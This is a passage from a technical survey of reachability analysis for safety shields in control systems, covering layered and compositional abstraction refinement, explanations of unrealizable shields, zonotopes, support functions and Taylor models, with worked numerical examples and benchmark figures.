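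They also double the time step from layer to layer. With short steps and large cells, a car could appear to stay in the same cell forever, as the 10-centimetre car could in a one-metre cell. But because the time steps differ, a move in one layer does not correspond to a move in another, so the program cannot join cells of different sizes in one game. Instead, it computes each step of the safety game within a single layer and stores the result as a set of the smallest cells, which it can use in every layer.

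The algorithm starts by computing all transitions in the coarsest layer and finding the cells from which some action avoids the obstacles for one step. It marks the other cells as only potentially losing, whereas an ordinary algorithm would discard them, and examines them again in the next finer layer, computing transitions for that region alone. It permanently discards whatever still fails in the finest layer. Then it returns to the coarsest layer with the smaller safe set and repeats the process until nothing changes. The method is called *lazy* because it computes transitions only where they are needed.

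The new algorithm changes layers after every step of the game, so it can use a large cell even if the cell's successors are safe only because of finer control near an obstacle. An earlier algorithm by the same group finished the game in the coarsest layer before moving to the next, so it kept large cells only if they formed a safe region by themselves. In a test system that circles the origin while the controller adjusts the radius, the earlier algorithm kept large cells in only a small area. With the new algorithm, large cells covered almost the whole safe region, and the computation took half as long.

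A harder test was keeping a voltage converter inside a small box of currents and voltages. The finest grid divides the box into 800 by 800 cells. With six layers, cells from the two coarsest layers covered most of the safe region, and the program was significantly faster than with a single layer. But with eight or more layers, the winning region came out empty. The cells in the eighth layer are 128 times as wide as those in the first.

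*Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018), by the same authors, extended the method to problems in which the system must also reach a target. They tested it on a simple vehicle with a position and a heading, subject to small disturbances. The single-layer computation took 3,408 seconds, three layers with all transitions computed in advance took 2,701, and the lazy version took 609. The savings disappeared as the number of obstacles grew. With 20 obstacles, the lazy version had to explore the whole finest layer and was slightly slower than the version that computed everything in advance.

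These guarantees apply only at the sampling times. Hsu and colleagues note that this is common practice and assumes that the cells and time steps are chosen so that a trajectory leaves no gaps between successive cells. A shield that must prevent collisions at every moment would also have to check the reachable set between samples, especially in the coarse layers, where the time steps are longest.

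### Dividing the system into parts

Even selective methods scale poorly to systems with many variables. In *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis*, Meyer and Dimarogonas (2017) divide the system into overlapping subsystems and refine a separate abstraction for each. Their example is an eight-room building with a ventilation control for each room. All the rooms start between 28 and 30 °C, and within two hours their temperatures must range from 26–28 °C at one end of the building to 20–22 °C at the other. A given plan sets a two-degree range for each room at the end of every half hour.

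The program works backward from the end of the plan. For each cell, it looks for a ventilation setting whose computed reachable set lies entirely within the usable part of the next cell. If it finds none, it splits either the current cell or a later one. For the two coldest rooms, no setting could bring the whole second-to-last cell into the final one, so the program split the second-to-last cell into four, and one quarter was usable. No setting could bring the cell before that entirely into this quarter, even after the program split that earlier cell into four. The program then divided the other three quarters of the second-to-last cell into twelve smaller cells, of which five were usable. That made the target large enough for all four parts of the earlier cell.

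Each subsystem treats the rooms it does not model as disturbances, but the method assumes that the other controllers keep those rooms within the plan. Meyer and Dimarogonas prove that the combined controllers fulfil the plan if the program succeeds for every subsystem. The program took 36 seconds in total, while the same refinement applied to the whole building had not finished after 64 hours.

They also compared how many reachable sets each approach has to compute. The figures without refinement assume a uniform grid as fine as the smallest cell that the compositional method used:

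| | Whole building | Five subsystems |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 6.55 × 10²⁰ | 544,000 |
| With refinement | at most 6.74 × 10¹⁵ | 9,933 |

Most of the saving comes from dividing the building into subsystems, and refinement reduces their work by a further factor of about 55. But each subsystem is analysed using only the range of its neighbours' temperatures, so its computed reachable sets are larger than those for the whole building, and it may need more splits to compensate. The authors therefore recommend the method for large systems whose parts affect each other only weakly.

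Meyer and Dimarogonas do not use counterexamples to choose the splits, partly because counterexamples in control problems are trees. Another reason is that many earlier methods split a cell exactly along the border between its good and bad states, which requires exact reachable sets. With over-approximations, the program can't locate that border precisely. The refinement may never find a suitable controller, even if one exists.

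### When refinement stops too early for a shield

Many of these methods stop once they have shown that the controller can win from the initial state. That is enough for designing a controller, but a shield also has to check actions that the winning strategy never uses.

Suppose the robot starts in a third state, 0, where the path is wide. Action $a$ keeps it there, and action $b$ takes it to state 1. If the abstraction still merges states 1 and 2 into $M$, the winning region is $\{0\}$, because the robot can repeat $a$ forever. The controller wins from the initial state, so the refinement ends. A shield based on this result blocks $b$ in state 0 because it leads to $M$, even though the robot could continue safely from state 1. Splitting $M$ would put all three states in the winning region and allow both actions in state 0.

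Meyer and Dimarogonas's program stops even sooner. It ends its search once it finds a way to follow the plan, and it stores only the first suitable ventilation setting for each cell. A shield made from this output would replace every other setting, including equally safe ones. Meyer and Dimarogonas suggest storing all suitable settings as an extension, so that a designer could choose the cheapest.

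AbsSynthe avoids the problem by solving the safety game on the full circuit after it has established that the controller wins, starting from all states not yet known to be losing. This yields the exact winning region and every safe response in it, which a permissive shield needs. But the program must then do the full-circuit computation that abstraction was meant to avoid, though with some losing states already removed.

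Svoreňová, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement*, aim from the outset to find the whole winning set, which contains all the states from which a linear system with random disturbances can meet its goal with probability 1. Each round of refinement sorts the cells into "yes", "no" and undecided. To establish a "no", they assume that the true position within each cell is always the one most helpful to the controller. If the controller fails even then, it fails from every real state in the cell.

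*Positive refinement* splits off the part of an undecided cell from which some input is certain to lead into "yes" cells. It also divides the inputs into groups and looks for states from which every input in a group works. *Negative refinement* splits off the part from which every input might lead into a "no" cell. The "yes" and "no" regions can only grow with each round, so a user can stop at any time with a correct partial answer.

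In their test, a controller had to push an object with a position and a velocity into a small target region. After three rounds, the game had grown from 13 states to 250, and the computing time from 3 seconds to 56 minutes. A direct computation on the continuous system found the winning set in two stages that took less than a second each, but did not provide a control strategy.

The refinement may also never end. Svoreňová and colleagues give the example of a 3-by-3 square with the middle unit square as the target. The controller can move the state by up to 1.5 in each direction, and the disturbance then shifts it by up to 0.5. The controller must aim exactly at the target's centre to be certain of landing in the target. Every starting point therefore needs a different input, so no finite set of cells with one input per cell can cover the square, although the controller can win from every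 point in it.

Deciding every state is not enough to make a shield fully permissive. Suppose the robot on the narrow path also has an action $c$, standing still, that is safe in both states. The merged cell $M$ is then winning because of $c$, so a method that refines only undecided cells does not split it. The shield allows $c$ but refuses $a$ and $b$ in both states, even though $a$ is safe in one and $b$ in the other. To recover these actions, the method would have to keep refining until it had decided every pair of cell and action.

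The same gap can arise with layers. Hsu and colleagues prove that their controller covers every state that the finest grid alone would cover. But their program accepts a large cell as soon as one action works for the whole cell, and it stores just one such action. A shield that used only these large cells could refuse actions that the finest grid would allow.

### Explaining why no shield exists

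Sometimes the winning region does not contain the initial state, so no shield can guarantee safety from the start. More refinement helps if coarse cells are the cause, but not if the safety rules contradict each other. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) addresses contradictory rules by searching for a short sequence of events that makes a violation inevitable.

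In one of their examples, the environment chooses a whole number $x$ at each step and the controller then chooses a whole number $y$. If $x$ is below 2, the next $y$ must be above 1. If $x$ is 2 or more, the current $y$ must be below $x$. The controller can satisfy either rule alone, but it can't satisfy both if the environment plays 1 and then 2, because the second $y$ would have to be a whole number above 1 and below 2.

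The method finds such sequences by writing out the rules for $k$ steps and using a solver to check whether the environment has moves that lead to a violation whatever the controller does. It starts with $k = 1$ and increases $k$ until it finds such a sequence or reaches a limit set by the user. The result is an *unconditional* explanation, because the environment's moves do not depend on the controller's.

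Some contradictions appear only if the environment can react. In another example, the rules include these:

- If $x$ is from 5 to 9, then a negative $y$ requires the next $y$ to be above 9, and any other $y$ requires the next one to be at most 9.
- If $x$ is from 10 to 15, the current $y$ must be below $x$.
- If $x$ is above 15, the current $y$ must be above $x$.

The environment plays 7 and looks at the reply. If $y$ is negative, it plays 10, and the next $y$ would have to be above 9 and below 10. Otherwise it plays 18, and the next $y$ would have to be at most 9 and above 18. This *conditional* explanation is a tree with two branches. Another rule in the example also allows an unconditional explanation, which is simpler to follow but takes four steps instead of two. Rodríguez and colleagues leave open which kind is better.

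If safety rules of this kind can't be satisfied, a conditional explanation of some length always exists, but an unconditional one may not. The method can translate the numerical rules into true-or-false variables before the search without changing whether a shield exists. Its explanations therefore always identify a conflict in the rules, never behavior added by the abstraction. For a shield built on coarse cells, a designer would first have to replay the environment's tree on the real system, as with the robot, to find out whether the problem lies in the cells or the rules.

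## Zonotopes and support functions for linear systems, 2005 to 2011

Splitting cells helps less if the program overestimates which states are reachable from each cell. From 2005 onward, researchers found ways to compute reachable sets for linear systems with hundreds of variables without carrying the over-approximation from one step into the next.

### Exact arithmetic with lists of generators

A linear system that moves in discrete steps multiplies its state by a matrix $\Phi$ and adds a disturbance from a set $W$. Its reachable sets $\Omega_n$ therefore follow the rule

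$$\Omega_{n+1} = \Phi\,\Omega_n \oplus W$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for the *Minkowski sum*, the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from the other. The rule is exact because any disturbance in $W$ can occur in any state.

Storing the result is harder. A program could list the corners of each set, but in $d$ dimensions a set may have more than $(2n)^{d-1}/\sqrt{d}$ corners after about $n$ steps (Le Guernic, Girard and Maler, 2006, *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs*). For ten variables and 100 steps, that is more than $10^{20}$ corners.

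A zonotope needs much less storage. Write $(c;\, g_1, \dots, g_p)$ for the zonotope with centre $c$ and generators $g_1, \dots, g_p$. Althoff (2015), in *On Computing the Minkowski Difference of Zonotopes*, gives the two operations as

$$\Phi\,(c;\, g_1, \dots, g_p) = (\Phi c;\, \Phi g_1, \dots, \Phi g_p)$$

$$(c;\, g_1, \dots, g_p) \oplus (c';\, h_1, \dots, h_q) = (c + c';\, g_1, \dots, g_p, h_1, \dots, h_q)$$

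Both are exact, and addition only joins two lists. With ten variables and a box of disturbances, 100 steps add 1,000 generators.

Moore's rotating square, 0.1 wide, has the generators (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05). A 45-degree turn changes them to about (0.035, 0.035) and (−0.035, 0.035), which describe the turned square itself. After eight turns the generators are back where they started, while a box redrawn around the square at each turn is 16 times too wide. If each step also adds a disturbance of up to 0.01 in each direction, the program appends the generators (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). After one step the set is an octagon, which the four generators represent exactly.

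### Shortening the list

Girard (2005), in *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes*, extended Kühn's approach to systems with uncertain inputs. The method again limits the number of generators by replacing small ones with a box, a step called *order reduction*. The order of a zonotope is the number of generators divided by the dimension. Lützow et al. (2025), in *Underapproximative Methods for the Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, note that many zonotope algorithms need more computation as the order grows.

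Take a zonotope centred at the origin with five generators:

$$(3, 1),\quad (-1, 2),\quad (0.4, 0.3),\quad (0.2, -0.3),\quad (-0.1, 0.2)$$

To box the three smallest generators, the program adds the absolute values of their coordinates. This gives 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 horizontally and 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8 vertically, so the new generators are (0.7, 0) and (0, 0.8). These two replace the original three, which makes the list one generator shorter.

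The set still reaches as far to the right and as far up as before, but it reaches further diagonally. The largest value of $x + y$ in a zonotope centred at the origin is the sum of the absolute values of $x + y$ over its generators. This is 4 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 5.9 before the reduction and 4 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 6.5 afterwards. If a safety rule requires $x + y$ to be at most 6, the check accepts the action with five generators and rejects it with four. Boxing all five generators would raise the value to 8.5. The error from boxing depends on the generators' directions as well as their sizes, since boxing a generator that lies along an axis does not enlarge the set.

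A single reduction adds little error, but the next step multiplies the surplus by $\Phi$ along with the rest of the set, so repeated reductions bring back the wrapping effect. Le Guernic and colleagues warn that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps.

One way to limit over-approximation is to choose each enclosure so that it touches the exact set in at least one direction. Kurzhanskiy and Varaiya preserve this contact by updating the direction at each step with the rule $\ell_{n+1} = (\Phi^{-1})^{\mathsf T}\ell_n$. But the directions can all converge. If $\Phi$ doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, the direction (1, 1) becomes (1/2, 2), then (1/4, 4), and after five steps it is almost vertical, as is the direction that started at (1, −1). The enclosures then bound the set's height precisely but not its width, which the system is stretching. Le Guernic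 and colleagues also knew of no algorithm of this kind with a bound on the overall error.

### Keeping errors out of the dynamics

Le Guernic and colleagues avoided the problem by reorganising the calculation. Two steps of the rule give

$$\Omega_2 = \Phi^2\Omega_0 \oplus \Phi W \oplus W$$

and $n$ steps give

$$\Omega_n = \Phi^n\Omega_0 \oplus W \oplus \Phi W \oplus \dots \oplus \Phi^{n-1}W$$

The program computes this with three sequences. It starts with $X_0 = \Omega_0$, $V_0 = W$ and $S_0 = \{0\}$, and repeats

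$$X_n = \Phi X_{n-1}, \qquad S_n = S_{n-1} \oplus V_{n-1}, \qquad V_n = \Phi V_{n-1}$$

The reachable set is $\Omega_n = X_n \oplus S_n$, where $X_n$ is the set the starting set has moved to. $V_n$ is the current effect of a disturbance that entered $n$ steps earlier, and $S_n$ is the sum of these effects over all disturbances so far.

The matrix multiplies only $X$ and $V$, which never gain generators and so never need simplifying. $S$ does gain generators, but because the matrix never multiplies it, the program can simplify $S$ without later steps rotating or stretching the added over-approximation. For $N$ steps, the work grows as $Nd^3$, even if the zonotopes are kept exact.

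To save memory, the program can add the smallest box around $V_{n-1}$ to $S$ instead of $V_{n-1}$ itself, and at the end add the smallest box around $X_n$. The sum of the smallest boxes around two sets is the smallest box around their sum, so the result is the smallest box that contains the true reachable set, however many steps the program has taken.

The contracting system from the discussion of wrapping shows the difference. It turns the state by 45 degrees at each step, halves all distances and adds a disturbance of up to 1 in each direction. If it starts at the origin, the computed half-widths are:

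| Step | New box around the whole set at each step | Separate sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 2.21 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 2.13 |
| Limit | 3.41 | 2.28 |

With a safety limit of 2.5 in each direction, the ordinary box check fails at the fourth step, even though the separate sequences show that the system stays within the limit forever.

In a test with 200 variables and 100 steps, exact zonotopes took 136 seconds and 133 MB, while boxes took 131 seconds and 3.7 MB. Boxes save little time because the program still has to multiply $V$ exactly.

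The method requires the same $\Phi$ and $W$ at every step. Otherwise, a disturbance's effect after three steps would depend on when it entered, and the program could not reuse the sets it has already added to $S$.

### Measuring only the directions that matter

Even the smallest box around the exact set can make a check reject a safe action. In the contracting system, the limiting box has a corner at (2.28, 2.28), where $x + y$ is about 4.55. If the rule requires $x + y$ to be at most 4, the check fails, even though the largest value $x + y$ can approach is about 3.61.

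A program can compute that value without constructing the set. The *support function* of a closed, bounded convex set $\Omega$ gives, for any direction $\ell$, the furthest extent of the set in that direction:

$$\rho_\Omega(\ell) = \max_{x \in \Omega}\ \ell \cdot x$$

For the rule above, $\ell$ is (1, 1). Le Guernic and Girard (2010), in *Reachability analysis of linear systems using support functions*, list formulas for common shapes. For a zonotope centred at the origin, the support function is the sum of $|g_i \cdot \ell|$ over the generators, as in the order-reduction example. For an ellipsoid it is a square root, and for a general polytope the program solves a linear optimisation problem. The operations on sets become operations on numbers and vectors:

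$$\rho_{\Phi\Omega}(\ell) = \rho_\Omega(\Phi^{\mathsf T}\ell), \qquad \rho_{\Omega \oplus W}(\ell) = \rho_\Omega(\ell) + \rho_W(\ell)$$

Instead of moving the set forward, the program applies the transposed matrix to the direction. Girard and Le Guernic, in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems using Support Functions*, start with $r_0 = \ell$ and $s_0 = 0$ and repeat

$$s_{n+1} = s_n + \rho_W(r_n), \qquad r_{n+1} = \Phi^{\mathsf T} r_n$$

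The answer after $n$ steps is $\rho_{\Omega_0}(r_n) + s_n$. In the example, the directions are (1, 1), (0.71, 0), (0.25, −0.25), (0, −0.18) and so on. The disturbance set is a square with half-width 1, so $\rho_W$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The contributions to $s_n$ are therefore 2, 0.71, 0.5, 0.18 and so on, and their sum approaches 3.61. Each step needs only one matrix-vector product, which takes work proportional to $d^2$.

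If a discrete-time linear system has convex starting and disturbance sets, and each safety rule limits one linear combination of the variables, this check adds no conservatism apart from rounding. It accepts the action exactly when the true maximum of each combination is within its limit.

Ruling out a collision with a bounded obstacle requires suitable directions. Suppose the reachable set is a disc of radius 1 around the origin and a thin post stands at (0.8, 0.8). The axis directions give a box from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, which contains the post. Adding the direction (1, 1) proves that there is no collision, because x + y is at most 1.41 on the disc but 1.6 at the post. Such a direction exists whenever the reachable set and the obstacle are convex, closed and bounded and do not meet, but the program has to find it.

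Le Guernic and Girard tested the method on a model of an electrical transmission line with 81 voltages and currents. The only question was how the voltage at the receiving end would respond to a sudden change at the other end, so a single direction was enough for an upper bound. The computation took 0.1 seconds. They also compared support functions with the 2006 algorithm on random systems over 100 steps, with zonotopes as the starting and input sets:

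| Variables | Directions | 2006 algorithm | Support functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 85.9 s | 0.28 s |
| 200 | 200 | 11.4 s | 11.1 s |
| 50 | 2,500 | 7.38 s | 9.83 s |

The large saving in time comes from using very few directions. With as many directions as variables, the two methods took about the same time. In *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018), Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues split the state into low-dimensional parts and analysed a continuous-time system with more than 10,000 variables, with modest losses in accuracy.

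### Covering the time between steps

So far, these bounds apply only at the sampling times. For a continuous system $\dot{x} = Ax + w$ with time step $\tau$, the matrix $\Phi$ is $e^{\tau A}$. Le Guernic and Girard cover the first interval with the convex hull of the starting set $X_0$ and an enlarged estimate of where it ends up:

$$\Omega_0 = \mathrm{hull}\left(X_0,\; e^{\tau A}X_0 \oplus \tau W \oplus \alpha_\tau B\right)$$

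$$\alpha_\tau = \left(e^{\tau\lVert A\rVert} - 1 - \tau\lVert A\rVert\right)\left(R_X + \frac{R_W}{\lVert A\rVert}\right)$$

Here $B$ is the unit ball, and $R_X$ and $R_W$ are the largest norms of points in $X_0$ and $W$, respectively. The enlargement is necessary because trajectories curve. For example, if a point circles the origin at distance 1 and one radian per second, its path bulges 0.00125 beyond the straight line between samples taken 0.1 seconds apart, and $\alpha_\tau$ is about 0.0052. Halving the step divides both the bulge and $\alpha_\tau$ by about four.

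The hull adds surplus of its own because it joins every starting point to every end point, while a real trajectory joins each starting point only to its own possible end points. This surplus is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(e^{\tau\lVert A\rVert} - 1\right)D_X$$

where $D_X$ is the diameter of the starting set. If the diameter and $\lVert A\rVert$ are both 1, the bound is 0.026 for steps of 0.1 and 0.013 for steps of 0.05, so it only halves.

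For each later interval, the program multiplies the previous set by $e^{\tau A}$ and adds $\tau W$ and another small ball, whose radius is proportional to $\tau^2$ for small steps. Over a fixed time $T$ there are $T/\tau$ steps, so these additions together contribute an error proportional to $\tau$. Le Guernic and Girard prove that no computed state is further from the true reachable set for its interval than

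$$\tau e^{T\lVert A\rVert}\left(\frac{\lVert A\rVert}{4}D_X + \tau\lVert A\rVert^2 R_X + e^{\tau\lVert A\rVert}R_W\right)$$

The error is therefore of first order in the step size. Users can make the sets as accurate as they want by taking smaller steps, which made Moore's rotating boxes worse. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The factor $e^{T\lVert A\rVert}$ can make this guarantee far too pessimistic. For a rotation at one radian per second over ten seconds, the factor is about 22,000. But rotation preserves distances, so without disturbances the actual error stays the same as in the first interval.

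The convex hull of two sets is easy to compute with support functions, because its extent in any direction is the larger of the two sets' extents. It is harder to compute with zonotopes, because the hull of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope and the program has to enclose it in one. Althoff and Frehse therefore combine the two representations (*Combining Zonotopes and Support Functions for Efficient Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*), which gives more precise polyhedra than support functions alone. Serry and Reissig (2021) extended first-order accuracy to linear systems whose matrices change over time (*Over-approximating reachable tubes of linear time-varying systems*).

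### What is lost at guards

A *guard* is the condition that makes a hybrid system switch modes, such as the temperature at which a thermostat turns off. The program must compute which states in the reachable set, if any, satisfy the guard, and where they go under the new mode's dynamics.

If the guard is a flat surface $c \cdot x = b$, support functions settle whether a convex set $S$ meets it. It does so exactly when

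$$-\rho_S(-c) \le b \le \rho_S(c)$$

Finding the states on the guard is harder, because there is no simple exact rule for intersections. Le Guernic and Girard, in *Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems Using Support Functions*, note that taking the smaller of the two sets' support functions in each direction gives only an upper bound. Suppose the reachable set is a disc of radius 1 around the origin and the guard is the vertical line $x = 0.8$. The disc meets this line at heights from −0.6 to 0.6. The line has no upper end, so the upper bound on height is that of the whole disc, which is 1.

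They get a better bound by considering lines that touch the disc. A line that touches it at angle $\theta$ meets the guard at the height

$$\frac{1 - 0.8\cos\theta}{\sin\theta}$$

and no state of the disc on the guard can be higher than that. At 90 degrees this gives 1 again. The lowest value is 0.6, at $\cos\theta = 0.8$, which is the exact answer. The program searches for the best angle, and it can stop at any time without becoming unsound because every angle gives a valid bound. In more dimensions, it first projects the set onto a plane. Frehse and Ray, in *Flowpipe-guard intersection for reachability computations with support functions*, show how to compute intersections with polyhedral guards to any desired accuracy.

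The program adds more surplus when it continues past the guard. Different states reach the guard at different times, so the program obtains a separate piece for each time step. Le Guernic and Girard replace these pieces with their convex hull, which adds the states between them, and continue from there. To measure the effect, they inserted an artificial guard into a five-variable system and kept the dynamics the same on both sides, so the true reachable set did not change. The computed set grew, especially when the reachable set met the guard almost at a tangent. Smaller time steps and more directions reduce this growth, but because of the hull, the program cannot be as accurate as it was without the guard.

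The number of directions at each guard also matters. In another test, an object moved across a plane divided into squares, each with its own preferred velocity. On the harder of two layouts, enclosing the states at each guard in boxes took 0.88 seconds. Using octagons took 54.77 seconds but gave a much smaller reachable set. Octagons took longer because the program must solve an optimisation problem each time it evaluates an octagon's support function, while for a box it only adds up a few numbers.

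## Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes for nonlinear systems, 1998 to 2021

In a linear system, one matrix moves every state in the set, so a zonotope stays a zonotope. A nonlinear system moves different parts of the set differently and can bend straight edges into curves. The program can either bound the bending or store the curved shape. Bounding takes little computation but works only while the set is small.

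### Linearising and adding the error back

In 2008, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*, reused the linear algorithms by treating the nonlinearity as a disturbance. At each time step, the program picks a point $x^*$ near the centre of the current set and replaces the dynamics $f$ with their linear approximation at that point. By Taylor's theorem, the error in component $i$ is

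$$\tfrac12 (x - x^*)^{\mathsf T} J_i(\xi)\,(x - x^*)$$

where $J_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f_i$ and $\xi$ lies somewhere between $x$ and $x^*$. Let $\gamma$ list the furthest distance of the set from $x^*$ in each coordinate. The error is then at most $\tfrac12\gamma^{\mathsf T}\max|J_i|\,\gamma$ in either direction. The program adds an interval of that size to the linear system as a disturbance, so the computed set contains every trajectory of the nonlinear system.

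The program needs the reachable set to bound the error, but it also needs that bound to compute the reachable set. Althoff and colleagues therefore fix in advance how far the error may enlarge the set during one step. If the error bound for the enlarged set stays within this limit, the step is valid. Otherwise, the program splits the set in two and continues with both halves.

There is also feedback from one step to the next, because a larger set has a larger error, which makes the next set larger still. Take the system $\dot x = -x - x^3$, which pulls every state towards 0, and let the starting set run from $-r$ to $r$. The linear approximation at 0 is $\dot x = -x$. The second derivative is $-6x$, so the error bound is $\tfrac12 r^2 \cdot 6r = 3r^3$. With very small time steps, the computed half-width follows

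$$\dot r = -r + 3r^3$$

If $r$ starts below about 0.577, the computed set shrinks, though more slowly than the true one. If it starts at 0.6, the set grows because the error term of 0.648 exceeds the inward pull of 0.6. The set becomes infinitely wide after 1.3 units of time, when all the system's actual states are within 0.15 of 0. A check based on this computation would reject the system whatever the safety limit.

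Splitting the set solves the problem here. Each half has a half-width of 0.3, and the pull on it is 0.38 while the error term is only 0.16, so both halves shrink. But if $k$ variables contribute to the error, halving the set in all of them produces $2^k$ pieces. Also, splitting a zonotope halves just one generator, so the two halves overlap in the whole zonotope formed by the others, and a split achieves little when there are many generators. Reducing the number of generators first reduces the overlap but enlarges the set.

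### A curve that no convex set can follow

Suppose one step of a system maps each $x$ between −1 and 1 to the point $(x, x^2)$, and there is an obstacle at (0, 0.8). The true set is a piece of a parabola that stays at least 0.74 from the obstacle. The tightest box around it runs from −1 to 1 horizontally and from 0 to 1 vertically. This box contains the obstacle, so a safety check that uses the box rejects a safe action.

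A tighter convex set would lead to the same refusal, even one computed from support functions in every direction. Any convex set that encloses the curve contains its two ends, (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and its lowest point, (0, 0). It therefore contains the triangle with these three points as corners, and the obstacle is inside that triangle.

The program could instead store the set as a formula, $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$ with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. If the first coordinate is 0, the second is too, so the obstacle is not in this set and the action is safe.

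### Taylor models

A *Taylor model* of a function $f$ is a polynomial $P$ together with an interval $I$ that bounds its error. In the definition that Makino and Berz, in *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, give, $P$ is the Taylor polynomial of $f$ around a point $x_0$, and

$$f(x) \in P(x - x_0) + I \quad \text{for all } x \in D$$

where $D$ is the domain, usually a box. The program calculates with the polynomial symbolically and uses interval arithmetic only for $I$ and for terms of too high an order to keep.

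Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, work through an example for $x$ between −0.693 and 0.693. They use these second-order models:

$$e^x \in 1 + x + \tfrac12 x^2 + [-0.112,\ 0.112], \qquad \cos x \in 1 - \tfrac12 x^2 + [0,\ 0.010]$$

When the program multiplies them, the $x^2$ terms cancel. It bounds the terms in $x^3$ and $x^4$, adds those bounds to the interval, and obtains

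$$e^x\cos x \in 1 + x + [-0.295,\ 0.485]$$

The Taylor model bounds $e^x\cos x$ between 0.01 and 2.18, which is looser than the 0.38 to 2 from interval arithmetic. It does better when the calculation uses $x$ again. For $e^x\cos x - x$, the $x$ terms cancel and the Taylor model gives a range 0.78 wide, compared with 3.0 for interval arithmetic. The true range is 0.23 wide.

A Taylor model is valid only on its domain. Neher and colleagues give an example in which a program computes $e^{\cos x}$ by inserting the model of the cosine into the model of the exponential without checking the domain. At $x = 0$, the result is an interval from 2.339 to 2.662, which misses the true value of $e$, about 2.718, because the cosine reaches 1, where the model of the exponential does not apply. A safety check with this error would be unsound. Recomputing the exponential's error interval for the range −1 to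 1 fixes the error but gives an interval four times as wide.

### Following a set through time

Berz and Makino applied Taylor models to differential equations in *Verified Integration of ODEs and Flows Using Differential Algebraic Methods* (1998). The polynomial in their Taylor models is a function of time and the starting state, so it still shows which later states come from which starting states.

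Neher and colleagues illustrate this with the system $\dot u = v$, $\dot v = u^2$. The starting values are $u = 1 + a$ and $v = -1 + b$, with $a$ and $b$ between −0.05 and 0.05. The program begins with a constant guess, inserts it into the right-hand side of the equations, integrates over time and repeats. After three rounds, it has a third-order polynomial in $a$, $b$ and time. At time 0.1 this gives

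$$u \in 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b + [-0.00006,\ 0.00008]$$

$$v \in -0.909333 + 0.19a + 1.01b + 0.1a^2 + [-0.00018,\ 0.00017]$$

To prove the intervals valid, the program substitutes each polynomial plus its interval into the same integral. If the result lies within the polynomial plus its interval, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution does too.

The polynomial for $u$ spans a range of 0.111, and the interval is about a thousandth as wide. Only the interval can wrap, because the program never encloses the polynomial in a simpler shape. But in the simplest version of the method, the interval wraps exactly as Moore's boxes did, and its width more than doubles in the second step. In Moore's rotation, boxes can grow 535-fold in one turn, so an interval that started at a thousandth of the set's width would end up more than half that width.

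*Shrink wrapping*, one of two remedies developed by Berz and Makino, removes the interval and enlarges the polynomial slightly to compensate. In an example by Neher and colleagues, with intervals of ±0.2 and ±0.1 on a set roughly 8 by 6 units, the polynomial grows by about 11 per cent. The technique resembles Moore's moving frame and fails in the same way when the frame flattens. *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) presents examples that point to a more serious problem, a flaw in the theorem behind the technique, along with a corrected version.

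*Preconditioning* writes the set as a composition of two Taylor models. The program advances only the outer model, which it can choose to keep the directions from becoming nearly parallel, as in Lohner's QR method. Bünger reviews several ways to choose the outer model, including QR and curvilinear coordinates, in *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases* (2021).

Neher and colleagues expect interval methods to perform as well as Taylor models on linear systems. Taylor models are better suited to nonlinear systems, especially with large starting sets or long time spans.

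### Flow\*

*Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, 2012) extended the method to systems that switch between modes. According to *Flow\* 1.2* (Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám, 2015), few set representations other than boxes had worked for nonlinear hybrid systems, and box-based programs generally had difficulty with systems of more than four variables.

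The program Flow\* takes a model, a time limit and a maximum number of mode switches. It computes a chain of Taylor models, called a *flowpipe*, that contains every state the system can reach within these limits, then checks whether the flowpipe overlaps the unsafe set (*Flow\** (2013)).

Preconditioning adds work to this check. *Technical Report* (2020) explains that the program must first combine each pair of Taylor models symbolically and rearrange the result into a form that gives accurate interval bounds. This can take a lot of computation for a long flowpipe.

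Flow\* also uses derivatives of the dynamics, so it has trouble when these are unbounded. In the tests in *Neural Abstractions* (2023), it could not handle two models with unbounded derivatives. On a third model, which had bounded derivatives but several nested functions, the errors became too large before the end of the time span.

### Keeping the quadratic terms

Althoff (2013), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets*, improved on linearisation by keeping the second-order terms of the dynamics and bounding only the third-order remainder. For a single variable, measured from the expansion point, the dynamics become $w + Ax + \tfrac12 Dx^2$ plus a remainder. One time step of length $\Delta t$ is then

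$$x(t + \Delta t) \in e^{A\Delta t}x(t) + \Gamma\left(w + \tfrac12 D\,x(t)^2\right) \oplus W, \qquad \Gamma = \int_0^{\Delta t} e^{As}\,ds$$

The set $W$ covers the remainder and the change in the quadratic term during the step. It is small for short time steps even if the current set is large, whereas the older method's linearisation error depends on the size of the whole set.

To find $W$, the program starts with a guess for the error, computes the reachable set for the time step, and bounds the error over that set. If the guess does not contain the bound, the program enlarges the guess and repeats the calculation. In later benchmarks this took one to three rounds.

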